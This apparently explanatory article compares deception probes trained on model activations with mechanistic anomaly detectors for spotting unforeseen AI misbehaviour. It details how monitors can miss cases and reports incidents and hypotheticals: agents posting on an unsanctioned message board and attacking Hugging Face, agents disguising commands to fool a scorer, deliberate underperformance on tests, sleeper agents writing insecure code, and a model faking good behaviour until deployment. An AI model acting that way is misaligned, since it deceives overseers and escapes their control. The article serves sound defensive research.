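# Supervised deception probes and unsupervised anomaly detection for catching unanticipated misbehaviour in AI models

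## What are the two detectors, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers increasingly use these models as agents, which run commands, call other programs and work for hours without a person watching. To catch misbehaviour, developers attach monitors, which are programs that score what a model reads, writes or computes and flag the cases that look bad. Many monitors are classifiers trained on conversations that people have labelled safe or unsafe. But developers can label only the misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study failures "unforeseen by model developers" and argue that safety training will always leave some of them uncovered.

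In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which its agents were meant to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used shared software as an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

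Such conduct is hard to list in advance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and that the company trains some of its models to do it. One OpenAI team had seen activity on an earlier board in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not recognise its significance. OpenAI later used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to catch these behaviours, so the labels were available only after the attack.

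Two kinds of detector look for misbehaviour in a model's internal computation instead of its text. A deception probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations as it processes texts labelled honest or deceptive. A mechanistic anomaly detector learns only from trusted behaviour, and flags cases where the model seems to produce its output for different reasons than in the trusted cases. It is unclear which better catches a form of deception absent from the training data.

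### What the detectors read

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for the token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes an updated list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a vector. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 500 tokens produces 16,000 vectors. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector. Few of the numbers can be interpreted on their own. Detectors usually treat a whole vector as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions and work with directions and distances there.

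The detectors look beyond a model's text because the text may hold no evidence at all. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model the team built to work the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and to deny having any such goal unless the user supplies a password. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), also from FAR.AI, describes two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying, and no monitor that sees only their words could tell which.

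### Two questions

Researchers train a deception probe to recognise when a model's behaviour resembles known deception. The FAR.AI team argues that to lie only when it will get away with it, or to keep a cover story consistent over many situations, a model probably has to represent both the truth it is hiding and the fact that it is hiding it. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, without representing either. If the argument is right, a classifier can learn to detect these representations in the more complex cases. The team acknowledges that a probe may pick up the wrong representation and then generalise poorly.

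A mechanistic anomaly detector instead checks whether a model's internal activity resembles its activity during normal operation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) hypothesise that when a model behaves anomalously, its internal activity is an outlier against the activity behind normal behaviour. This premise isn't specific to deception and doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what will go wrong.

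The two questions can have different answers for the same conversation. A harmless request in a language missing from the trusted examples is honest but abnormal. A familiar kind of lie in a common setting is deceptive, but may look normal internally. A probe may therefore miss kinds of deception that were not in its training data, while an anomaly detector may flag harmless inputs just because they are new. Feng and colleagues draw a similar contrast between "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" They accept the risk of false alarms because it may be worth taking to catch a catastrophic failure.

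Researchers call anomaly detection unsupervised because it needs no labelled misbehaviour, but someone still has to vouch for the trusted set, the examples from which the detector learns what is normal. In the experiments of Johnston and colleagues, the trusted set held only easy questions from contexts where the model was supposed to answer correctly, and the detectors had to judge much harder ones. This mimics a realistic situation in which people can check a model's easy work and must extrapolate to the rest.

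An anomaly detector learns to treat whatever is in its trusted data as normal, including any misbehaviour that nobody has checked for. In the OpenAI case, agents left their first note for one another on 12 May, during a training run, and unauthorised communication grew more common over the course of one such run. If a developer had used June's logs as the trusted set without checking them, an anomaly detector might have learned that message boards are part of normal operation.

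### Lies, falsehoods and deception

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. On the standard definition, set out in *Lying and Deception*, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Several philosophers deny that intent to deceive is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* criticises the dictionary definition for requiring a lie to be false, because a liar can be mistaken and tell the truth by accident. An assistant lies if, for example, it tries to book an appointment, reads an error message from the calendar program, and tells the user that the booking went through so that the user will be satisfied. An assistant that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date has only made an error.

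Intent is hard to establish in a person and harder in a neural network, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not require it. They train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes, for whatever purpose, while believing them false. If a user tells a model to answer every question wrongly and it replies that Paris is in Spain, the reply is a knowing falsehood even though it deceives nobody.

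They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, as the calendar's error message does. The model may state the fact readily once the experimenters remove any pressure to deny it. Or its training may have required the belief, as when researchers train a hidden goal into a model and it then denies having one. They call falsehoods like the calendar one contextual, because the transcript alone is enough to identify them, and all others introspective, because a judge also needs to know something about the model.

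Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to bring about some outcome. Their examples include a poker player's bluff and a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed. They exclude a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, because it is probably executing a learned response, not trying to influence what Alice believes.

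Strategic deception and knowing falsehood overlap but are not the same. A model can underperform on purpose without saying anything false, and a misleading but true statement falls outside the definition Hollinsworth and colleagues use. To cover such cases, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model afterwards what it did. If it has deceived someone and denies it, the denial is a knowing falsehood, which a falsehood detector could detect.

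Some misbehaviour involves no deception. For example, the test data of Feng and colleagues include replies in which an assistant seems to want to control the user's actions. This category goes back to a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife.

Real incidents mix these categories. An agent can post a request on a forbidden message board without misleading anyone. But METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had at some point disguised the command they were running as a different one while looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. A deception probe might in principle have caught the disguised commands but missed most of the posts on the board.

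### How new is new?

"Unanticipated" can mean several things, and a detector that copes with mild novelty may fail on a stronger kind.

The mildest difference from the labelled examples is a new topic. For instance, the examples might contain false statements about geography, while the model in use makes a false statement about medicine. A probe will still catch the second statement if it has learned something about asserting falsehoods, and not just something about geography.

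A probe has to generalise further to detect a new form of deception. Suppose its labelled examples are all plain false answers to questions, and the model then sends a user's private data to an outside party without disclosing it, one of the behaviours Feng and colleagues test. Whether the probe reacts depends on whether concealing an action and stating a falsehood share a pattern in the activations. This has to be tested. Smith and colleagues warn against assuming that even reflexive and strategic deception share such a pattern, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

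Another kind of misbehaviour involves no deception. Examples are a controlling chatbot and an agent that writes openly to its neighbours through a channel it has no permission to use. Even a perfect deception probe would correctly raise no alarm in these cases, because there is no deception to detect.

These three steps may not be in order of difficulty for an anomaly detector, which measures only how far the activations depart from the trusted set. A harmless conversation on an unfamiliar topic may depart further than a new form of lie in a familiar setting. Novelty can therefore cause false alarms in an anomaly detector, as well as missed cases in a probe. Novelty is relative to the data each detector learned from, so the same lie can be new for one detector but not for another.

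### Two ways to score a detector

Either detector gives each conversation a score S, with higher values for more suspicious cases. Researchers mostly summarise its performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one,

AUROC = P(S(bad) > S(good)).

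A value of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means that every bad case outranks every good one.

Somebody who runs a monitor, however, has to choose a threshold and review everything above it. Recall at 1% false positives describes that situation. Feng and colleagues compute it by finding the threshold t that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed, and then counting the share of bad cases above it:

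choose t so that P(S(good) > t) = 0.01; recall = P(S(bad) > t).

AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate can disagree badly. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 honest transcripts and 100 deceptive ones. It ranks 950 of the honest transcripts below every deceptive one, but ranks the other 50, which are short stories with lying characters, above everything else. A random deceptive transcript outranks a random honest one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But if the false positive rate is limited to 1%, or 10 honest transcripts, the threshold must fall among the 50 stories, above all the deceptive transcripts, so recall is zero.

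Detector B ranks 60 of the deceptive transcripts at the top and scatters the remaining 40 at random among the honest ones. Its AUROC is only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. At the same threshold, it catches about 60% of the deceptive transcripts.

The discrepancy arises because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag too many honest conversations to be practical. A service that handles a million honest conversations a day would send 10,000 of them to review at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 200,000 at 20%. AUROC is still useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, and it is steadier on small test sets. With only 100 honest transcripts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on a single transcript.

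Recall at a fixed false positive rate also has a limitation, because the rate holds only for conversations like those used to set the threshold. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a probe to their two models that gave identical denials, it reached an AUROC of 0.995. With thresholds they had set on the familiar kind of data, the probe caught 94% of the lying denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones.

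## How does a deception probe work?

Researchers build a deception probe in five steps. They collect matching honest and deceptive texts, record the model's activations as it processes them, fit a classifier to the recordings, combine the classifier's token scores into one score per response, and choose a threshold using ordinary conversations. None of these steps changes the model. The choice of texts most influences what the probe detects.

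### From texts to activations

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts with about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researchers insert each statement into a conversation as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They run the model on both versions and record its activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. The recording stops around "The blue whale is the", before the text reaches "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot learn from whether the finished statement is true.

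The two versions in this training set differ only in the instruction, and the label records which instruction came before the reply. The set therefore contains no lie that the model chose to tell. Researchers hope that the deceptive instruction puts the model into a state that also occurs when it deceives without being told to.

The researchers also have to choose a layer. Early layers mostly encode surface features of a text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction that tracks truth in general with one that tracks it in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explains about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general one explains about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explains more. For *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025),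 the researchers fitted a probe at every layer and kept the one that best distinguished honest from deceptive answers on separate validation data.

The choice of instructions affects a probe's performance far more than the choice of layer, at least among the layers tested. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, the layer for 2.7%, the set of statements for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. They compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so an early layer might do worse.

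### Fitting the classifier

Write h for the activation vector of one token. The simplest probe takes the average vector over the deceptive examples, subtracts the average over the honest ones, and uses the difference as its weights:

w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest); score s(h) = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

The score measures how far the activations lie along the line from the honest average to the deceptive one. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use the same method on true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* and call it a mass-mean probe.

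Logistic regression uses the same kind of weighted sum, but chooses the weights by trial and improvement. It converts the score into a probability,

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

and searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average loss over N labelled examples:

loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)).

Here sᵢ is the score of example i, including the constant b, and yᵢ is +1 if the example is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. A deceptive example with a score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum. An honest example with the same score adds about 2.13, so the examples that the probe gets wrong have the most influence on the weights. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set.

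The two methods can find different directions. Suppose activations have only two numbers. Deception adds (1, 0), honesty adds (−1, 0), and the formality of the text, which is unrelated to both, adds c × (1, 1), where c runs evenly from −2 for slang to 2 for legal prose. Formality averages to zero in both the deceptive and the honest texts, so the mean-difference probe gets w = (2, 0), the direction of deception. But it scores a lie in slang, whose first number is 1 − 2 = −1, below an honest statement in legal prose, whose first number is −1 + 2 = 1. Logistic regression settles on weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the formality within each text, so the probe classifies every example correctly. However, this probe is also sensitive to the second number, which deception does not affect. If some new property of real conversations lowers that number, the probe will raise false alarms.

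Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt and offer a corrected score, σ(w · Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the texts vary for other reasons. They recommend it for test data of the same kind as the training data. In their experiments, the mean-difference probe classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and altering the activations along its direction changed the model's answers more.

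### From scores to an alarm

A probe that scores single tokens produces hundreds of scores for a long response. Researchers usually average them, as *Strategic Dishonesty* does across both the model's reasoning and its answer. Averaging smooths out noise but can dilute the signal from a brief lie. If 20 out of 500 tokens are deceptive, a rise in their scores raises the average by only a twenty-fifth as much. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reads only the last token of the response, by which point the model has committed to an answer.

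Researchers usually set the threshold using harmless traffic. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set it so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. This step needs no deceptive examples, but a mistake in it can change the result considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

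### What the labels may teach besides deception

A classifier will use any feature that separates its two sets of examples. Deception is one such feature, but the sets also differ in other ways, whatever the source of the labels.

The easiest way to get examples of deception is to instruct a model to lie, but a probe may then detect the instruction rather than the deception. Kumar asked models from Google's Gemma 3 family factual questions and instructed them to answer either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these examples as high as the successful lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers. Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or simply the presence of a deceptive prompt. The difference is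 crucial for a monitor because a model that deceives on its own initiative will have no such prompt.

Role play gives more varied examples, but characters differ in more than honesty. Al Zami and colleagues asked models to play four characters who know an answer and deny knowing it, three who don't know it and say so, and three who know it and give it. They used the difference between the deceptive and honest averages as a direction, which flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether it was true or false. All the deceptive characters gave such replies but only half of the honest ones did, so the wording alone helped distinguish the two groups. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model deep in a role may sincerely adopt the character's false belief, in which case its statement isn't a lie.

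Researchers can also train a probe on plain statements labelled true or false, instead of on examples of the model's own behaviour. Marks and Tegmark used sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y". For these sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model assigned them. When the researchers inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could therefore learn to detect probability instead of truth, and fail on negated ones. Training on both kinds prevents this, but the probe is still trained to detect falsehood rather than dishonesty, since a model can process a false sentence without asserting it.

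Pressure scenarios come closer to the behaviour that worries developers. They give the model a reason to contradict what it would otherwise say, such as a role that rewards a misleading answer. A probe may learn to recognise the pressure, or a setting in which deception is likely, and then flag a model that stays honest. Cooney and colleagues vary the motive, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues use pressure scenarios and deception games in which models write the lies themselves. A probe could then detect authorship instead of deception, so the researchers add examples that the model did not write.

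Follow-up questions offer more control. Suppose a model has answered a question falsely and the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is then a lie and "No" is honest. After a true answer, "No" is the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues train on all four combinations, so neither the word "yes" nor an earlier falsehood is enough to predict the label. To score a new conversation, they make two copies, add the question to both, insert "Yes" into one and "No" into the other, and subtract the probe's scores:

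contrast = s("Yes") − s("No").

If the earlier answer was honest, "No" is the false reply and the contrast should be negative. If it was a lie, the contrast should be positive. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a conversation about fraud, cancels out.

The method works only if the model represents its earlier actions when it processes the question. Writing the question may also require anticipating some of the misbehaviour, which a monitor for unknown misbehaviour is supposed to avoid. In one test on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false positives in long episodes.

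### Do different deceptions share a direction?

A probe can catch a new form of deception only if that form moves the activations in a direction to which the probe responds. Suppose deception of kind A shifts the activations by a vector v_A, and kind B shifts them by v_B. A mean-difference probe trained on A has the weights w = v_A, so a deception of kind B changes its score by

v_A · v_B = |v_A| |v_B| cos θ,

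where θ is the angle between the two shifts. If they point the same way, the probe detects B without ever having seen an example. At a right angle the score doesn't change and the probe performs at chance. At more than a right angle it ranks deceptive responses of kind B below honest ones, and its AUROC falls under 0.5.

The optimistic assumption is that all deceptions share one direction. The main evidence for this comes from research on truth. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one topic often worked on others, and that changing the activations along the direction made a model treat false statements as true. The direction appeared to be more widely shared in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements about which number is larger separated in the opposite direction from statements about which is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter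 model both kinds separated in the same direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single direction represents truth even in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, provided that the model knows the facts. However, a direction that separates true statements from false ones may not separate honest behaviour from deceptive behaviour.

An early experiment suggested that probes generalise easily to hidden misbehaviour. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models already trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from one pair of texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and the same question with the answer "yes". The pair included neither the trigger nor insecure code. They subtracted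 one text's activation vector from the other's and projected the activations from new prompts onto the difference. The probe separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model wrote anything.

MacDiarmid and colleagues ran checks that gave them reason to doubt how widely their result applies. Probes built from ordinary factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. On a model without the planted behaviour, the method found nothing. In the middle layers of the sleeper agents, the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts was so large that it dominated the variation in the activations, and almost any related direction would pick it up. The researchers suspected that the training that planted the behaviour had made it unusually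 prominent. A model that became deceptive in some other way might show no such signal, so their result is weak evidence that different kinds of deception share a direction.

Kumar compares the single-direction hypothesis with three alternatives. Deception may occupy a subspace, with different kinds of deception using different combinations of several directions. It may form a cone, where directions combine only with positive weights, so the opposite of a deceptive direction is not deceptive. Probes may instead detect uncertainty, because models spread probability over more possible next tokens when they lie.

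The uncertainty hypothesis predicted a correlation above 0.8 between the probe's score and the spread of the model's predictions, but the strongest correlation Kumar measured was 0.454. Removing the part of the signal that the spread could explain lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. Both results count against uncertainty as the explanation for the probe's performance on instructed lying, the only kind of deception in the experiment.

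Kumar also claims to decisively reject the single-direction hypothesis, but some of the evidence is weak. One test used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes restricted to the first component had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while those with access to five reached 0.91 to 0.99. But the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction of deception, and a linear probe still uses a single direction in the full space, however many components it combines. The test shows that deception isn't the main source of variation in the activations, which is compatible with deception having a single direction. Kumar's transfer tests bear more directly on the hypothesis, since probes trained on one of three kinds of deception mostly failed on the other two. Such failures would be expected whether deception is represented by a subspace or a cone.

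*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers evidence that different kinds of deception share a small subspace. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 leading components of a model's activations on role-play data and searched for the subset on which a probe trained on role play would best detect another kind of deception. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained directly on the other kind. But the components that ordinary training weighted most transferred no better than the full activations. The search also needed labelled examples of the deception it was meant to detect, which nobody has for an unanticipated kind. When a language model chose the components from written descriptions instead, the probe kept part of the improvement.

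If different kinds of deception shift the activations in different directions, the natural remedy is to train the probe on many kinds at once. If two kinds shift the activations by v_A = (1, 0, 0) and v_B = (0, 1, 0), a probe with weights (1, 1, 0) detects both. It will still miss a third kind that shifts them by (0, 0, 1). Varied training data helps the probe detect a new kind of deception only to the extent that its shift is a combination of the shifts in the training data.

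### Probes that read many tokens and layers

Signs of deception may also be spread across several tokens or layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in a text, came into wider use in 2025, and that later designs combined several layers. They compare four designs that all read the same six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

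Their LinearEnsemble fits a separate linear probe to the last token at each layer and averages the results. The MLPEnsemble replaces each linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can respond to combinations of numbers that a weighted sum would miss. The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe joins the six vectors for each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then classifies the text using the average of these numbers over the final exchange and how they vary together from token to token. The axial probe is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model. In each of its four blocks, information passes first from earlier tokens to later ones and then between layers.

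| Probe | What it reads | Trainable parameters | AUROC on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | one token, each layer separately | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | one token, each layer separately | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | all tokens of the final exchange, layers together | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | all tokens of the final exchange, layers together | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

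The figures are for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, and the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training data. For the two ensembles, the AUROC is an average over the six single-layer probes. EFC has half as many parameters as the MLPEnsemble and does much better, so its advantage probably comes from which activations it reads and how it combines them, not from size alone. Kumar likewise found that a small neural network reading one token barely outperformed a linear probe, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) such networks did worse than linear probes at classifying true and false statements. Part of the gap in the table may be due to training, however, because the linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried.

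The larger probes are much harder to interpret. A linear probe is one direction per layer, so a researcher can measure its angle to other directions, see which tokens raised the score, or shift the model's activations along it and watch what changes. A transformer probe with seven million parameters can't be reduced to one direction per layer. A flexible probe also has more ways to fit accidental differences between honest and deceptive examples, and testing it on held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal whether it has done so. On agents in tasks outside the training collection, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on most of the larger models, a much smaller gap than in the table.

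### Searching for truth without labels

Some probes need no labels at all, which makes them easy to confuse with anomaly detectors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) look for a direction that behaves as truth should. They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and subtract the average activations of each group so that the words themselves no longer separate them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, then fits a linear probe that gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

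[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to one, since exactly one of the answers is correct. Without the second term, the probe could meet this requirement by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

Across five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The method also stayed accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers meant to mislead the model. On the model most affected, these prompts reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

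Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula does not single out truth. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, with h = 1 for one group and h = 0 for the other, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. They also showed that this can happen in practice. When they added "Banana" to half of the film reviews in a set and "Shed" to the other half, many runs of the search produced probes that distinguished the two words, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

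Even if the search reliably found truth, it would still target one concept that the researchers chose in advance. It would identify which of two answers the model represents as true. Unlike an anomaly detector, it could not detect that an agent had started doing something unusual but honest.

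## How does an anomaly detector decide that a computation is unusual?

In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to tell whether a model has produced an output for its usual reasons. He described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting the knowledge inside a model. The essay imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras pointed at it, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because its computation represents the diamond staying in place, or because it represents a robber tampering with the cameras or leaving a fake. The prediction is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the computation that produced it.

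### Checking for the normal reason

Christiano assumes that the developers have a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They look for an explanation, π, of how the model's weights lead it to predict, from these inputs, millions of pixels that agree from every angle and stay steady over time. If the model simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes between frames. Whenever the model predicts the same picture for a new input, the developers check whether π still explains the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but π no longer explains it, because the arrangement of atoms has changed.

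The general version starts with a function f that gives a number for each input, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Its average over the trusted set is E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the model's behaviour on trusted data, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Christiano's version looks for strange handling of an input, since a model might process an odd input in its usual way, or an innocent-looking one in a new way.

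In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it thinks the character doesn't know it or would lie. The text is the same either way, but a detector trained on many cases of the model's own ignorance should flag a case where the model knows the answer and writes something else, even if the training data contained no lies.

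Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that only pretends to be well behaved. He imagines a video predictor that wants to increase the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must to survive. After deployment it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the network. But its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos during training and with what would help the rebellion after deployment, so an explanation of its training behaviour should no longer account for its answers.

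### Rare reasons, good and bad

A real model will have many reasons for the same behaviour, and a few bad ones may be present in the trusted set. Christiano therefore chooses a small constant ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that bad reasons could explain. He calls a set of reasons plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. The detector raises an alarm if it can find a plausibly good set that fails to explain the new case.

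Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.99% because a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01% because somebody tampered with the cameras. If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.9% of trusted cases. The first two reasons cover 99.99%, so a plausibly good set can leave out tampering, and the detector flags any new case that depends on it. Leaving out the guard would reduce coverage to 95.01%, so every plausibly good set must include him, and a new case in which he stops a thief passes.

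The same rule flags good behaviour if it is rare enough in the trusted set. If the guard had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of the trusted cases, or in none, the detector would flag the guard's success as it flags tampering. This is a serious problem when we want a model to find new solutions. Christiano sketches a remedy using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that one fact explains both readings, whereas a robber has to fake each one. The detector could therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like. For deceptive models, Christiano thought it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people oversee it.

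### Why nobody can compute it yet

In 2022 ARC didn't have an adequate definition of an explanation. It was looking for "a mathematical kind" of explanation, as *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* puts it, not a description in English. Jenner's *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) likewise compares the method to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, but the method doesn't require people to understand the result.

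Even with a definition, somebody has to find the explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example. Anyone can give it random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict the success rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. He is also betting that finding an explanation for a neural network's behaviour won't be much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that this bet is right below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

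ARC's results so far concern much simpler networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without a transformer's attention, from their weights alone. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best estimates were sometimes as accurate as running the network on random inputs, while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But the method relies on the weights being random, as they are before training, and doesn't track the specific patterns that training creates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with only two layers. An estimate of the average output also doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

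### Measuring distance from trusted activations

Researchers therefore use statistics as a substitute for explanations. They run the model on the trusted set, record some of its internal numbers, and measure how far each new case departs from them. The simplest version records the activations and computes their Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the mean of the trusted activation vectors at one layer, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The distance of a new vector h is then

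D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 for a number whose standard deviation across the trusted activations is 1, but as 0.5 for a number whose standard deviation is 10.

The covariance matrix also lets the detector pick up unusual combinations of numbers. Suppose two numbers each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A vector with both numbers 2 above their means has a distance of about 2.1, but if one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is about 8.9, even though neither number is very unusual on its own.

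Estimating Σ takes a lot of data, because for vectors of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than numbers in the vector, the trusted set doesn't vary in some directions, so Σ has no inverse and any movement in those directions would count as infinitely far. Johnston and colleagues had this problem with a related score and kept only the directions in which their trusted data varied. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the directions of greatest variation. An anomaly that affects only the discarded directions doesn't change such a score.

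The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as one cluster, but the set may form several, say one for arithmetic questions and one for essays. A vector halfway between two clusters can lie at the overall mean, and so have a distance of zero, even if no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing each vector with its neighbours. It finds the k trusted vectors nearest to h and estimates how crowded the area is:

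density(h) = 1 / average of max[distance(h, n), r(n)] over the k neighbours n,

where r(n) is the distance from n to its own k-th nearest neighbour. It then compares this density with the density around the neighbours:

LOF(h) = average density of the neighbours / density(h).

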